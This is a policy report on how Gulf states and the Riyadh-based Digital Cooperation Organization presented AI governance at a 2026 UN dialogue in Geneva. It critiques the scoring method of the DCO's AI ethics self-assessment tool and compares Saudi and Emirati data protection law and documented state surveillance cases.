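On 7 July Alghamdi met separately with Gilbert Houngbo, head of the International Labour Organization; Sangbu Kim, the World Bank's vice-president for digital and AI; and Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA President Highlights Saudi Leadership in Responsible AI Governance During Geneva Meetings*, they discussed cooperation, the ethical use of AI, and future risks to societies and labour markets. Alghamdi also promoted ICAIRE and Saudi tools for managing risk and assessing how ready organisations are for AI.

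The newspaper reports no agreement, funding or joint project from any of the three meetings. The only definite result was an invitation to the Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September.

Alswaha met ministers from Qatar, Pakistan, Costa Rica and Barbados. MCIT's *Communications Minister Holds Bilateral Meetings in Geneva to Strengthen Partnerships in AI* (2026) reports that the talks explored partnerships in AI, digital infrastructure and training, but again announces none.

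Saudi Arabia's role in the UN's capacity-building network gives it a stronger claim to a practical contribution. Senegal's minister, speaking for the network, said Saudi Arabia and Kenya had initiated it in 2025. The network aims to share expertise, widen access to data and compute, and help countries with national AI strategies. That work is closer to Alswaha's promise to reduce the AI gap than anything reported from the bilateral meetings, but the transcript of his speech does not mention the network.

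The speech does not mention the Secretary-General's proposed global AI fund either. Pakistan and Zimbabwe called for progress on the fund, but none of the four Gulf ministers who spoke in the plenary offered money for it.

### Qatar

Mohammed Al Mannai, Qatar's communications minister, said Qatar had three aims. It wanted everyone to have access to computing power and open-source models, including in Arabic. It wanted safe models and compatible rules, because the dangers of insecure AI cross borders. It also wanted AI to respect human rights and international law, which Al Mannai called a fundamental principle and a matter of trust.

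This was the clearest commitment to human rights by any Gulf minister in the plenary, and it went beyond the Group of 77's statement, which left human rights out. But the minister did not say which uses of AI Qatar would forbid or how a person could complain.

Al Mannai also announced that Qatar would launch a Global Initiative on AI, a coalition that other countries could join. The transcript gives no members, budget or date. It is also unclear how the coalition's work would differ from that of the UN network, the DCO and the other AI groupings.

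### Bahrain and a possible treaty

Bahrain made the Gulf proposal with the greatest potential legal effect. Its telecommunications minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Ahmed Al Khalifa, said on 7 July that Bahrain was working with the DCO towards a global treaty on AI risks and was leading "exploratory work for initiating a study" for that initiative. Governments would still have to complete the study, agree to negotiate and write a text before any of them could sign a treaty.

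Binding rules would have some support. Eswatini's prime minister said voluntary principles were not enough, and Bangladesh, a DCO member, asked for a framework with binding legal obligations. Pakistan, which holds the DCO presidency, warned against letting "the rules of a few become binding on the many". Bahrain would therefore have to overcome differences within the DCO before approaching the United States, which favours voluntary cooperation with companies.

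The Council of Europe already has an AI treaty, the Framework Convention, which Poland and Lithuania promoted. Poland called it the first binding treaty to connect AI with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Bahrain described its own treaty initiative in terms of safety, cooperation and "respect for national policy priorities". That last condition might attract governments that dislike the European convention, but it could also let each of them decide how much of Bahrain's treaty to follow.

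The rest of the speech was mostly about Bahrain's record. The country is writing a national AI strategy and adopted the Gulf Cooperation Council's AI ethics framework in 2025. It has moved about 85 per cent of government computing work to the cloud. The minister was proud that Amazon had opened its first Middle East cloud region in Bahrain in 2019, but did not mention that Iranian attacks had damaged an Amazon data centre there in March.

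### Oman and Kuwait

Ali Al Shidhani, the communications official who later signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, led Oman's delegation. According to Times of Oman's *Oman participates in first session of UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), he said Oman was able to help shape responsible AI and ready to work with the UN on "safe, reliable and sustainable" systems that support people's prosperity and dignity. The article does not make clear whether he said this in a session or to the press. *Geneva* (2026), from Oman's Foreign Ministry, says Oman took part in discussions and workshops but gives no policy positions.

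A co-chair called on Oman during the safety discussion on 7 July, but the transcript contains no Omani statement and no explanation for its absence. The next recorded speech is by an academic from Mexico. Oman's delegate may have been out of the room, as several others were that morning.

No Kuwaiti minister spoke in the plenary on either day. This may not have been Kuwait's choice, because the second plenary ran out of time and the chair apologised to countries still waiting. Governments could also submit written statements. In February, when Kuwait handed the DCO presidency to Pakistan, the Kuwaiti minister Omar Saud Al-Omar said his country had advanced responsible AI governance during its term, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus positioned as EU gateway at DCO general assembly in Kuwait* (2026).

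### The six states compared

The table covers the ministers' plenary speeches, with Okaz's account added for Saudi Arabia and the newspaper report used for Oman.

| State | Access | Safety | Sovereignty | Human rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Narrow the gap with the two leading countries | Brief reference to OECD principles | Not raised | Make AI access a right (Okaz only) |
| UAE | Access for the many | Prevent AI from becoming tyrannical | Not raised | Not raised |
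| Qatar | Compute and open models, including in Arabic | Secure models and compatible rules | Not raised | A fundamental principle |
| Bahrain | Share benefits and build capacity | Explore a treaty on AI risks | Respect national priorities | Not raised |
| Oman | Not raised | Safe and reliable AI | Not raised | Refers to people's dignity |
| Kuwait | No plenary speech | No plenary speech | No plenary speech | No plenary speech |

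The Gulf states put much less emphasis on sovereignty than the Arab Group had in its June statement, and only Bahrain came close to raising it. Their views had probably not changed, but the Group of 77 had already asked for "policy space" for developing countries in its statement, so ministers with three minutes each could concentrate on what their own countries had to offer.

The Gulf states also did little to coordinate those offers. Saudi Arabia and Qatar both wanted better AI in Arabic, and their ministers met in Geneva, but neither government announced a joint model. Only Bahrain mentioned the Gulf Cooperation Council's shared ethics framework, and no minister spoke on behalf of all six states.

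## The Digital Cooperation Organization's session and its guidebook for policymakers

Bahrain told the Dialogue that it was working with the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) towards a global treaty on AI risks. That week the DCO launched the DCO Ethical AI Guidebook for Policymakers (the Guidebook), a non-binding manual that contains a template for a national AI law. If a parliament in Africa or Asia adopts that template, choices made by the Riyadh-based organisation will bind people and companies there.

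### The session and AlYahya's panel

The DCO launched the Guidebook at "Responsible, Trusted, and Safe AI for Prosperity: From Principles to Practice", a session it ran with SDAIA and ICAIRE. The DCO says that policymakers, international organisations, companies, academics and civil society groups took part. Its statement quotes only AlYahya and credits SDAIA and ICAIRE as partners for the session, but does not say that they helped write the Guidebook.

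The session may not have taken place on 8 July, the date Cyprus Mail gives. The DCO's statement, issued that day, does not give the session's date, so the newspaper may have used the date of the statement instead. The session was a side event without UN endorsement.

On her separate panel in the Dialogue's main programme, AlYahya presented the perspective of the "World Digital Majority", according to the DCO. That phrase covers far more people than the DCO's 16 member states, which have just over 800 million people combined, about a tenth of the world's population. An intergovernmental body can normally speak only for its members.

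### Capacity and principles

In the DCO's statement on the launch, AlYahya argued that countries lack the capacity to act on agreed principles for AI. She said the world "does not lack principles", because everyone already agrees that AI must be responsible, trustworthy and inclusive. She also said that more than half of the world's nations are "not holding the pen" while others design the rules of the AI age.

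A guidebook can help with only one of these complaints. It may make it easier for a ministry in Djibouti to write an AI policy, but it does not give Djibouti any more say over how American and Chinese companies build their models.

DCO staff compared the AI frameworks of the OECD, UNESCO, the G20 and individual countries and found that most shared the principles of transparency, accountability, fairness, human rights and a focus on people's well-being. The DCO had added its own set of principles to these 17 months before the Geneva launch.

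Governments can agree on the wording of a principle but disagree about what it requires. In its own policy paper on the subject, the DCO (2025) accepts that principles can be interpreted differently across cultural, religious and historical contexts. For example, two governments can both endorse privacy but disagree about whether police may use facial recognition at a protest. More training would not settle that disagreement, because the governments want different things.

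Another difficulty is that the UN has produced much more AI guidance than training. On 7 July, UNESCO's assistant director-general presented a count of 623 AI capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, according to the United Nations transcript. These included 508 AI tools and 498 research products, but only 152 entries for training and reporting on outcomes. The categories add up to far more than 623, so some initiatives were probably counted more than once. The assistant director-general said that training and fellowships were increasing.

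If governments outside the UN system have the same problem, people who know how to use a manual will help them more than another manual would. The DCO's *Ethical AI* lists a capacity-building course among its resources, and its description of the wider programme mentions training for people with different levels of expertise. Neither the listing nor the description gives the number of officials who have taken part.

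### From the Riyadh Declaration to the DCO Principles

The Guidebook rests on two earlier texts. The older one is the Riyadh Declaration of September 2022, which all 11 countries that were then DCO members signed. Bangladesh, The Gambia, Ghana, Greece and Qatar joined the organisation later. SDAIA issued the press release in which the DCO (2022) set out the declaration's seven pillars:

1. closing the digital divide
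2. empowering underprivileged communities
3. promoting digital development
4. ensuring fairness and non-discrimination
5. driving innovation in AI
6. using AI to combat climate change
7. international collaboration and cooperation

Only the fourth is mainly about harm AI itself can do. The others are about spreading the technology or using it for good, much like the Saudi and Emirati speeches in Geneva four years later. The members also promised to improve AI literacy and digital infrastructure, adopt ethical guidelines, and work out how AI could advance human rights.

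The DCO later checked how well the seven pillars covered five principles common in AI ethics. It found privacy only "partially implied" by the declaration's wording on handling data, and accountability "implicit" in its requirements for monitoring and safeguards. These findings help to explain why the organisation wrote a second text.

That text is the DCO Principles for Ethical AI (the DCO Principles). The organisation's secretariat drafted them, and all 16 member states adopted them in February 2025. They are:

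- **Accountability:** identifiable people or organisations answer for what an AI system does, at every stage from design to use.
- **Transparency and explainability:** people know when they are dealing with AI and can find out how it reached a decision.
- **Fairness and non-discrimination:** developers and users of AI look for bias and correct it, including bias from rules that seem neutral.
- **Privacy:** organisations protect personal data, obtain explicit consent and guard against cyberattacks.
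- **Sustainability and environmental impact:** the energy and other resources that AI consumes count against its benefits.
- **Human-centred development and social benefit:** AI serves human well-being, and its users can give feedback.
- **Human autonomy and oversight:** a person can review what the system does and intervene.

Unlike the Riyadh Declaration, the DCO Principles mostly concern the conduct of whoever builds or uses an AI system, and some of the detail is quite demanding. Explanations must be clear enough for affected people to challenge a decision. Where nobody can explain a system's inner workings, the organisation using it should explain the outcome and document its quality checks. Organisations may protect trade secrets, and they should offer a human alternative where appropriate.

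The paper uses the word "must" throughout, but the DCO says the principles are "not intended to be restrictive". A company that ignores them breaks the law only if its country has enacted them.

In its wording on discrimination, the DCO gives gender, nationality, race, age, disability, ethnic origin and cultural background as examples of protected characteristics. It omits religion and political opinion, which are both in Article 2 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The words "such as" leave the list open, but a drafter who copied it into a statute as a closed list would leave unprotected the people who, in some countries, are most likely to need protection.

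### How the Evaluator works

The DCO AI Ethics Evaluator (the Evaluator) turns the DCO Principles into an online questionnaire. The DCO developed it with a consultancy, Access Partnership, according to Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #173 Building Ethical AI* (2024). Kuwait's communications minister announced its launch in Geneva in July 2025, a year before the Guidebook. The organisation explains the method in DCO's *Responsible and Ethical AI* (2025), a guide for users. An assessment has five steps:

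1. The user registers and chooses a role. A developer creates or trains an AI system, and a deployer uses one in its work.
2. The user enters a country and describes the system, including its technology, its data, its field of use and how many people it could affect.
3. The user answers questions about the severity and likelihood of risks in six categories, and can mark any of them "not applicable".
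4. The Evaluator calculates a score for each category and rates it low, medium or high.
5. The user receives a chart of the results, recommendations that become more demanding as the risk rises, and a report to download.

The information from step 2 is only for statistics and doesn't change the questions or the analysis. A shop that uses AI to recommend shoes therefore gets the same questions as a ministry that uses it to screen asylum claims, and only their answers can distinguish the two. Some questions distinguish such uses well. For example, the question about the most sensitive type of decision the system makes has five possible answers, from basic data processing to decisions affecting fundamental rights.

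The DCO has seven Principles but only six risk categories, because it combined accountability with human oversight to keep the questionnaire short. A good answer about one can therefore partly offset a bad answer about the other. For example, a hospital might have a named manager for its diagnostic system but no doctor with time to check the results. The guide's overview of the categories also lists the same three specific risks under transparency as under accountability, which looks like a copying error.

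### The scoring

Users rate severity from 1 (minimal) to 5 (critical) and likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain). For each category, the Evaluator averages the severity ratings, averages the likelihood ratings and multiplies the two results:

**category score = average severity × average likelihood**

The score ranges from 1 to 25. The guide defines a low risk as "exactly 1 or 2", a medium risk as above 2 and up to 9, and a high risk as above 9. The privacy and oversight examples below come from the guide, and the other three apply its rules to new cases.

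| Case | Severity | Likelihood | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 4 | 3 | 12 | High |
| Human oversight | 2 | 3 | 6 | Medium |
| Critical but rare harm | 5 | 1 | 5 | Medium |
| Minor but almost certain harm | 2 | 5 | 10 | High |
| Very low ratings on both | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.56 | None stated |

The third and fourth rows show a familiar weakness of multiplying the two ratings. A critical harm, such as a death or a wrongful imprisonment, rates as high only if its likelihood rating is above 1.8. Below that, it ranks behind a minor nuisance that happens all the time. The DCO could correct this by rating any category with a critical harm as high, however rare.

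The last row shows a gap in the definitions. "Exactly 1 or 2" covers only whole numbers, but averages are usually not whole numbers, so a score of 1.56 falls in no stated band. The website may treat everything up to 2 as low, which would be sensible, and the DCO could fix the guide by changing a few words.

Averaging before multiplying causes a more serious problem. Suppose a clinic's privacy category contains only these two risks:

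| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Severity × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' records leak | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Staff see a few unneeded details | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average ratings | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The leak is critical and almost certain, but its category scores 9 and is rated medium. If the Evaluator multiplied severity by likelihood for each risk before averaging, the category would score 13 and be rated high. Averaging first understates the danger when the most severe risks are also the most likely, and overstates it when they are the least likely. In the second case, a risk rated 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood and another rated 1 and 5 together give a category score of 9, although each scores only 5 by itself.

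The rating matters because it determines which safeguards the Evaluator recommends and how soon the user should repeat the assessment.

| Rating | Full assessment | Quick review | After a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Every 6 months | Every 2 months | Immediately |
| Medium | Every 12 months | Every 4 months | Within 1 month |
| Low | Every 18 months | Every 6 months | Within 2 months |

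The clinic would therefore wait a year for its next full assessment when it should wait six months at most.

Users also need to know the facts before they rate a risk. The ministry in the earlier example wrongly refused 2.1 per cent of all benefit claims, but 12 per cent of those that relied on translated documents. Officials who rate the severity of discrimination at 4 might rate its likelihood at 2 if they have seen only the overall figure, which gives a score of 8 and a medium rating. If they have seen the figure for translated claims, they might rate the likelihood at 4, for a score of 16 and a high rating. The Evaluator has no access to the claims, so it cannot check which rating is right.

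### What the Guidebook adds

The Evaluator is for people who build or use a particular AI system, whereas the Guidebook is for governments deciding what rules those people should follow. According to the summary on the DCO's website (DCO, 2026), the Guidebook matches the DCO Principles to categories of risk, as the Evaluator does, and covers institutions, risk assessment and policies based on human rights, with examples from healthcare, public services and education.

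The guidebook's advice depends on a country's maturity, meaning how developed its institutions and skills are. This is sensible, because a law requiring companies to get approval for risky AI systems achieves little if the government has nobody to examine the applications. The OECD, which has its own toolkit for governments, likewise concluded that AI policy must reflect institutional capacity and digital maturity.

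The Guidebook divides policy levers, the means a government can use to influence behaviour, into soft, medium and hard. The summary does not define them, but DCO's *Responsible AI Governance*, an earlier report, describes the two ends of the range. At one end is voluntary self-governance, meant to encourage investment, and at the other is regulation with strict enforcement. Medium levers presumably fall between them. For an AI system that reads X-rays, the choice might look like this:

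| Lever | What the government could do | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | Publish guidance asking hospitals to test the system on local patients | A few people who can write good guidance |
| Medium | Let public hospitals buy only systems that come with such test results | Procurement staff who can read the results |
| Hard | Require a regulator's approval, with fines for suppliers that evade it | A law, a regulator, testers and courts |

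A country with few specialists might reasonably begin with the middle row, because the country is already a customer and can refuse to pay. Any approach based on maturity risks letting a government call itself immature for as long as it likes. To prevent this, the Guidebook would need to tie each stage to a date or a measurable condition, but neither appears in the summary.

The three templates are the most practical part. They cover a national AI law, public procurement of AI systems, and human rights impact assessments, which examine, before a government uses a system, how it could affect people's rights.

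In a March bulletin on AI in government, the DCO (2026) had already advised governments to secure four things in procurement contracts from the outset: the ability to audit the system, the ability to move data to another supplier, performance benchmarks, and remedies. It also called for a named person to be accountable for each system, and for ways to report incidents and obtain redress. A hospital that signs a contract without an audit clause, for example, may have no way to investigate a system its doctors have begun to distrust.

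Sanchez-Graells's *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* quotes a UN working group's finding that states are largely buying and using AI without adequate safeguards such as human rights impact assessments. The group reported effects on human rights in areas including healthcare, social protection, financial services and taxation. With a ready-made assessment, governments could at least no longer say they didn't know how to do one.

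The Council of Europe also offers a tool of this kind, called HUDERIA, which public bodies and companies can use to assess what AI systems could do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Like the tool from the Saudi-founded DCO, HUDERIA is guidance without legal force, which is common for such tools.

### Influence through a model law

The template for an AI law could matter most for Gulf influence. Governments with small legal departments often start from another country's law, whose drafters have already chosen the definitions, exceptions and regulator's powers. The European Union has influenced data protection law abroad partly in this way. Developing countries could use a DCO template instead of copying EU law, and several of them have a vote in the DCO.

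On the page describing its ethical AI programme, the DCO says it wants members' rules to be compatible and the DCO Principles to be "uniformly upheld". This is hard to reconcile with the paper that contains the principles, where the DCO promises flexibility for each country's circumstances. Cyprus and Greece already have to apply the EU's AI Act, whatever the template contains. A shared template could still give the other members common definitions and reporting forms, which would make it easier for a company approved in Jordan to sell in Morocco.

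The programme is also meant to raise the organisation's own standing. Its first objective is to position the organisation "at the forefront" of ethical AI, listed before giving member states a tool to assess risks. Launching the Guidebook in Geneva during a week of UN meetings served the first objective whether or not any government later used it.

### The limits of self-assessment

AlYahya introduced the Evaluator in 2025 as a way to turn members' shared values into "real, enforceable action", according to Zawya's *The Digital Cooperation Organization launches the DCO AI Ethics Evaluator* (2025). At the launch she called ethical standards "non-negotiable", as quoted in Arab News' *DCO launches new AI ethics tool to advance responsible technology use*.

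The DCO is much more cautious on the Evaluator's opening page. It does not guarantee that the results are accurate or complete, and it tells users not to treat them as binding guidance, official policy or a definitive measure of risk. It also accepts no responsibility for decisions based on them. Such disclaimers are normal for a free tool, and a small organisation could hardly accept liability for every AI system in 16 countries, but they also mean that nobody can enforce the results.

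Using the Evaluator is voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide can ignore it. Those that do use it rate themselves. A developer hoping to sell a recruitment system has a reason to choose a likelihood of 2 rather than 3, and a user could mark an awkward question "not applicable". No inspector checks the answers, and no published audit compares the scores with independent testers' findings. A company could still show a favourable report to customers who do not know how it was produced.

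The DCO could reduce these problems cheaply. It already collects each user's country and field of use for statistics, so it could publish the number of assessments and the spread of ratings. It could also have independent reviewers repeat a sample of assessments using the original evidence. If the reviewers often found higher risks than the users had, governments would know to trust the scores less.

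### Why a small ministry might still use them

Despite these faults, the Evaluator may be better than nothing for a ministry with two or three people working on AI. Without a questionnaire, a health official who is offered a diagnostic system may ask only about its price and overall accuracy. The Evaluator would prompt the same official to ask who can override the system, whether it works equally well for different groups of patients, and where their data goes. The official would then notice if the supplier did not answer.

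The tools are also free, and a government can require its own suppliers to use them even though they are otherwise voluntary. A finance ministry could require every bid for an AI contract to include a completed assessment and the evidence behind each rating, and pay a university to check the riskiest ones. Self-assessment would then be the first stage of review. States that could not yet run an AI regulator could still do this, because it would need only one rule and a modest budget.

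The argument is weaker for decisions that could do serious harm. On the opening page, the DCO advises anyone who needs official policy recommendations or strategic planning to consult experts, but a shortage of experts is the problem AlYahya wants to solve. An official who relies on a medium rating for a system that decides who receives benefits or asylum may be worse off than one who has no rating and knows the risk has not been examined.

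### Use so far and the UNESCO comparison

When the DCO launched the Evaluator, it said that delegates from several member states and from companies had "expressed interest in piloting" it, but did not name them. By early December 2026 there was no public record of a named government completing an assessment or basing a law on the Guidebook. The Guidebook had been out for about five months, too short for most legislation. The Evaluator had been available for 17 months, long enough for a pilot, though a government could have run one without announcing it.

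The DCO also has competition, some of it from its own partners. SDAIA worked with ITU on a framework for assessing how ready countries are for AI, and presented it in Geneva the same week the Evaluator launched. Three months later, the DCO added the AI-REAL Toolkit, which Cyprus Mail's *DCO unveils AI-REAL Toolkit at G20 to advance responsible AI adoption* (2025) describes as a resource to help its members navigate AI responsibly. A ministry with two specialists could spend much of their time choosing among these tools.

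UNESCO's readiness assessment is the closest international comparison, but it examines a whole country, including its laws, institutions and skills, while the Evaluator examines one AI system at a time. UNESCO designed it to help governments apply its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which covers eleven policy areas, according to the OECD database. A government could use UNESCO's assessment to find out whether it has the staff and legal powers for a hard lever, and then use the Guidebook to find a draft law or procurement contract that those staff could enforce.

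## Gulf AI law and practice compared with the principles promoted in Geneva

The Guidebook contains a template for an AI law. In mid-2026, neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE had such a law. Both relied on older laws about data, crime and media, and on non-binding AI guidance.

The Digital Cooperation Organization's *Rights by Design* (2025) had already recommended that member states go further, with human review of significant AI decisions, remedies for people harmed, public audits, and oversight bodies that can impose penalties. It also found little evidence that AI policymakers in those states worked with human rights specialists. The UAE is not a member, but its minister told the Dialogue that an independent judiciary protects people from tyranny, so it is fair to apply the same standards to the UAE.

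### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has no AI statute and has announced no plan to write one, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. Despite its name, the draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 concerns data storage, and would let foreign entities store data in the kingdom under their own countries' laws. SDAIA publishes ethics principles and guidelines on generative AI and deepfakes, but these are not legally binding unless another law makes them so.

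In April 2026 SDAIA consulted on a firmer measure, a draft Responsible AI Policy. It would cover government bodies as well as companies, non-profit groups and individuals, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation*. The draft sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and adds duties on testing, monitoring and non-discrimination. Access Partnership, the consultancy that helped the DCO build the Evaluator, saw a clear shift from broad principles to structured expectations. But Digital Policy Alert describes registration as a private-sector duty, so a ministry's system might never appear on the register.

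Saudi Arabia's main binding rules for AI are in its data protection law, which SDAIA enforces. Companies face fines of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), or double that for repeat violations. In 2025, SDAIA's committees issued 48 decisions confirming violations, according to Riyadh Daily's *Personal Data Protection Law Committees to Impose Penalties on Confirmed Violations*. Alsubaie's *Saudi Arabia's data protection authority steps up enforcement* explains that the cases included unlawful data collection, weak security and marketing messages sent without consent. Clyde & Co's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026) reports that businesses in several sectors were receiving notices and indictments by March 2026.

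This is real enforcement, and the UAE has nothing comparable at the federal level. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the violations in these accounts are ordinary failures in handling personal data.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has no standalone federal AI law, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data*, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates* lists none as forthcoming. The country's AI charter, issued in June 2024, sets out 12 ethical principles and is not binding, according to Latham & Watkins.

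The UAE's federal data protection law took effect in January 2022 but is still incomplete. The Cabinet was supposed to issue detailed regulations within six months of the September 2021 decree, and organisations would then have six months to comply. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (June 2026) reported that the regulations still did not exist, so the compliance period had not started. The Data Office, which was meant to hear complaints, had never become fully operational.

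Two financial free zones in the UAE, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, have their own data protection laws. Their commissioners issue decisions and impose sanctions, so the country has people who know how to enforce such laws.

On 14 June 2026, three weeks before the Dialogue, the government merged the Data Office into a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority with Al Olama as chairman. According to the Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, it is responsible for leading the AI strategy, increasing the digital economy's share of GDP, running national data platforms and setting standards for AI. Al Tamimi & Company could not tell whether the Authority would have enforcement powers.

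The Data Office was also attached to the Cabinet, but legislation gave it financial and administrative independence (UAE government, 2021). The new Authority was announced as reporting directly to the Cabinet, with no promise of such independence. In Geneva, Al Olama praised the separation of powers, but in the UAE he leads both the government's adoption of AI and the body most likely to supervise it.

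### The under-15 social media ban

The UAE can write detailed technology rules when it wants to. On 17 June 2026 it banned children under 15 from having social media accounts, and parents cannot consent to an exception. The UAE Cabinet's *Regulation of Children's Access to Social Media Platforms* (2026) requires platforms to:

- verify users' ages by an approved method, which rules out simply asking them
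- find and disable accounts that under-15s already have
- restrict risky features for 15-year-olds, such as open live streaming and intensive recommendation algorithms
- stop targeting children with advertising based on tracking

The National Media Authority enforces the content rules and the telecoms regulator enforces the technical duties. Either can block a platform completely. Platforms have 12 months to comply, and Baker McKenzie's *Legislation issued banning under-15s from social media* gives the deadline as June 2027. The ban therefore could not be enforced in 2026, although the underlying child safety law took effect that January.

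The resolution has a scope, named regulators, penalties and a deadline, none of which the AI charter provides. It also fits poorly with the state news agency's account of Al Olama's Geneva address, in which he urged countries to move away from regulation. However, the resolution does not mention AI chatbots, and it requires periodic risk assessments rather than the child-specific testing before release that Guterres wanted.

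Critics say such bans are hard to enforce and can push children towards less supervised parts of the internet, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE Announces Social Media Ban for under-15s*. The bans also raise privacy problems, because a platform cannot identify children without checking adults too. The permitted methods of checking age include government digital identity, official documents with biometric matching, and AI that estimates age. The Cabinet limits how long platforms may keep biometric data and documents, but adults who criticise officials anonymously may still be reluctant to show identification to the platform they use.

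### The other four states

Three of the other four have a general data protection law. All three make exceptions for the state, and Oman's is the broadest.

| State | Data protection law | Treatment of the state | AI instruments the DCO listed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 2016 | Exceptions for security, foreign relations and crime | National strategy; guidelines on secure use |
| Bahrain | 2018 | Exempts security bodies' national security work | "Standalone law"; procurement guidelines |
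| Oman | 2022 | Exempts public bodies carrying out their legal functions | National programme; policy on AI systems |
| Kuwait | No general law; rules for telecoms and internet providers | Not applicable | No formal strategy |

The AI law in Bahrain's entry was only a proposal, an early stage of legislation, when the upper house approved it in April 2024. The entry for Kuwait comes from an earlier Digital Cooperation Organization report, which also advised members to consider an independent authority that could act against AI developers and users.

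### What a resident could do

If a ministry's AI system combines a resident's travel, health and bank records and refuses the resident a housing benefit, the DCO Principles of privacy, accountability and human oversight apply directly.

**Privacy.** In Saudi Arabia, the resident can ask the ministry for the personal data it holds about them. The Saudi Ministry of Investment's *Personal Data Protection Law* (2025), an English text of the statute, covers ministries. But a public body may collect data from other sources, and use it for new purposes, when the public interest or security requires it. It may also restrict access for security reasons, and must refuse access where disclosure would harm the kingdom's reputation, a ground that has little to do with privacy. The statute does not specifically require the ministry to tell the resident that AI made the decision.

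The UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) gives people the right to learn, free of charge, about decisions based on automated processing of their data. However, it exempts government data, government entities, and personal data held by security and judicial authorities. A person might still have a claim if a state-owned company ran the automated system, because the law's definition of an establishment includes such companies.

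**Accountability.** A Saudi resident can complain to SDAIA about a ministry and sue for compensation, including for moral harm, but punishing the ministry is harder. The law's English text applies fines to persons with a "special natural or legal capacity", which probably means private people and companies. It leaves public bodies to discipline their own staff. SDAIA's president appoints the penalty committee and must approve its decisions. Anyone the committee penalises can appeal to a court, but the law provides no such appeal for someone whose complaint SDAIA rejects.

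SDAIA may also not be an impartial judge of other ministries' AI, because it promotes the technology and runs government data systems itself. The Board of Grievances, the Saudi administrative court, is more independent and can annul an official decision whether or not AI was involved. Emirati courts also hear claims against the government. In either country, the resident would have to challenge a decision without a guaranteed explanation of how the system reached it.

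On paper, the Emirati law provides for more human oversight than the Saudi law. People can object to automated decisions that seriously affect them, unless a contract, another law or their own consent allows the processing, and they can ask for a person to review the decision. The Saudi statute's list of rights includes neither right. SDAIA's guideline for government calls for human review of all generative AI outputs, according to CMS, but it is only guidance, and it may not apply to a system that scores benefit claims, since such a system need not be generative.

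Because of the government exemption, a job applicant rejected by an Emirati company's software has more rights on paper than a family refused a benefit by a ministry. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said in January 2026 that responsibility and authority "must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). The principle is good, but her speech does not give residents a right they can enforce. This gap in rights will affect more people as AI agents take over government work.

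| Could the resident... | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| learn that AI was used? | No specific right in the statute | Right does not apply to ministries |
| contest the decision before a person? | No specific right in the statute; guidance for generative AI | Right does not apply to ministries |
| reach an independent body? | Courts, after or alongside a complaint to SDAIA | Courts, but no complaint under the data law |

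### Surveillance and online expression

Gaps in data protection matter more where the state watches its critics. The best-documented Emirati case is that of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights defender. In August 2016 he received text messages with a link offering secrets about torture in UAE prisons, and he forwarded them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Citizen Lab's report, *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016), describes how researchers opened the link on a test iPhone and captured Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. The technical evidence of an attack was strong, but the researchers inferred that the UAE government was responsible from the target, earlier attacks on him and the servers involved.

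The authorities arrested Mansoor in March 2017, and UN human rights experts called for his release within days. The government accused him of using social media to publish false information that harmed national unity and the country's reputation. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2018, and he received a further sentence in a mass terrorism trial in 2024.

American prosecutors later provided separate evidence of Emirati hacking. In September 2021, three former US intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay more than $1.6 million to resolve Justice Department charges over hacking services they had provided to the UAE government through an Emirati company. This evidence is more persuasive than an anonymous leak because the men accepted the facts in a formal agreement.

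An older dispute involves G42, the company behind the Abu Dhabi AI campus. In December 2019 The New York Times, citing US officials and its own investigation, reported that Emirati intelligence used the messaging app ToTok to spy on users. The Associated Press then found company records naming G42 as the sole shareholder of the app's company. ToTok's co-founder denied the spying claim, and the Emirati telecoms regulator said the country's rules prohibited unlawful interception. The intelligence assessment behind the report was never published.

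In the Pegasus Project of July 2021, journalists working from a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers identified Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain among NSO's likely clients. Amnesty International's technical team examined 67 of the phones and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37. These forensic results deserve more weight than the list, because a number's presence on it did not prove that anyone had hacked the phone. The UAE called the claims about it "categorically false", a Saudi official said the kingdom did not condone such practices, and NSO disputed what the list was.

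A month later, Citizen Lab's *From Pearl to Pegasus* (2021) identified nine Bahraini activists whose phones had been hacked and attributed at least four of the cases to Bahrain's government with high confidence. The government rejected the findings as unfounded.

UN experts have relied on weaker evidence too. In January 2020 two special rapporteurs, Agnès Callamard and David Kaye, called for an investigation into a suspected hack of Jeff Bezos's phone through a WhatsApp account belonging to the Saudi crown prince. They relied on a forensic report by a consultancy that had found a jump in outgoing data after a video arrived, but not the spyware itself. The Saudi embassy in Washington called the allegation absurd.

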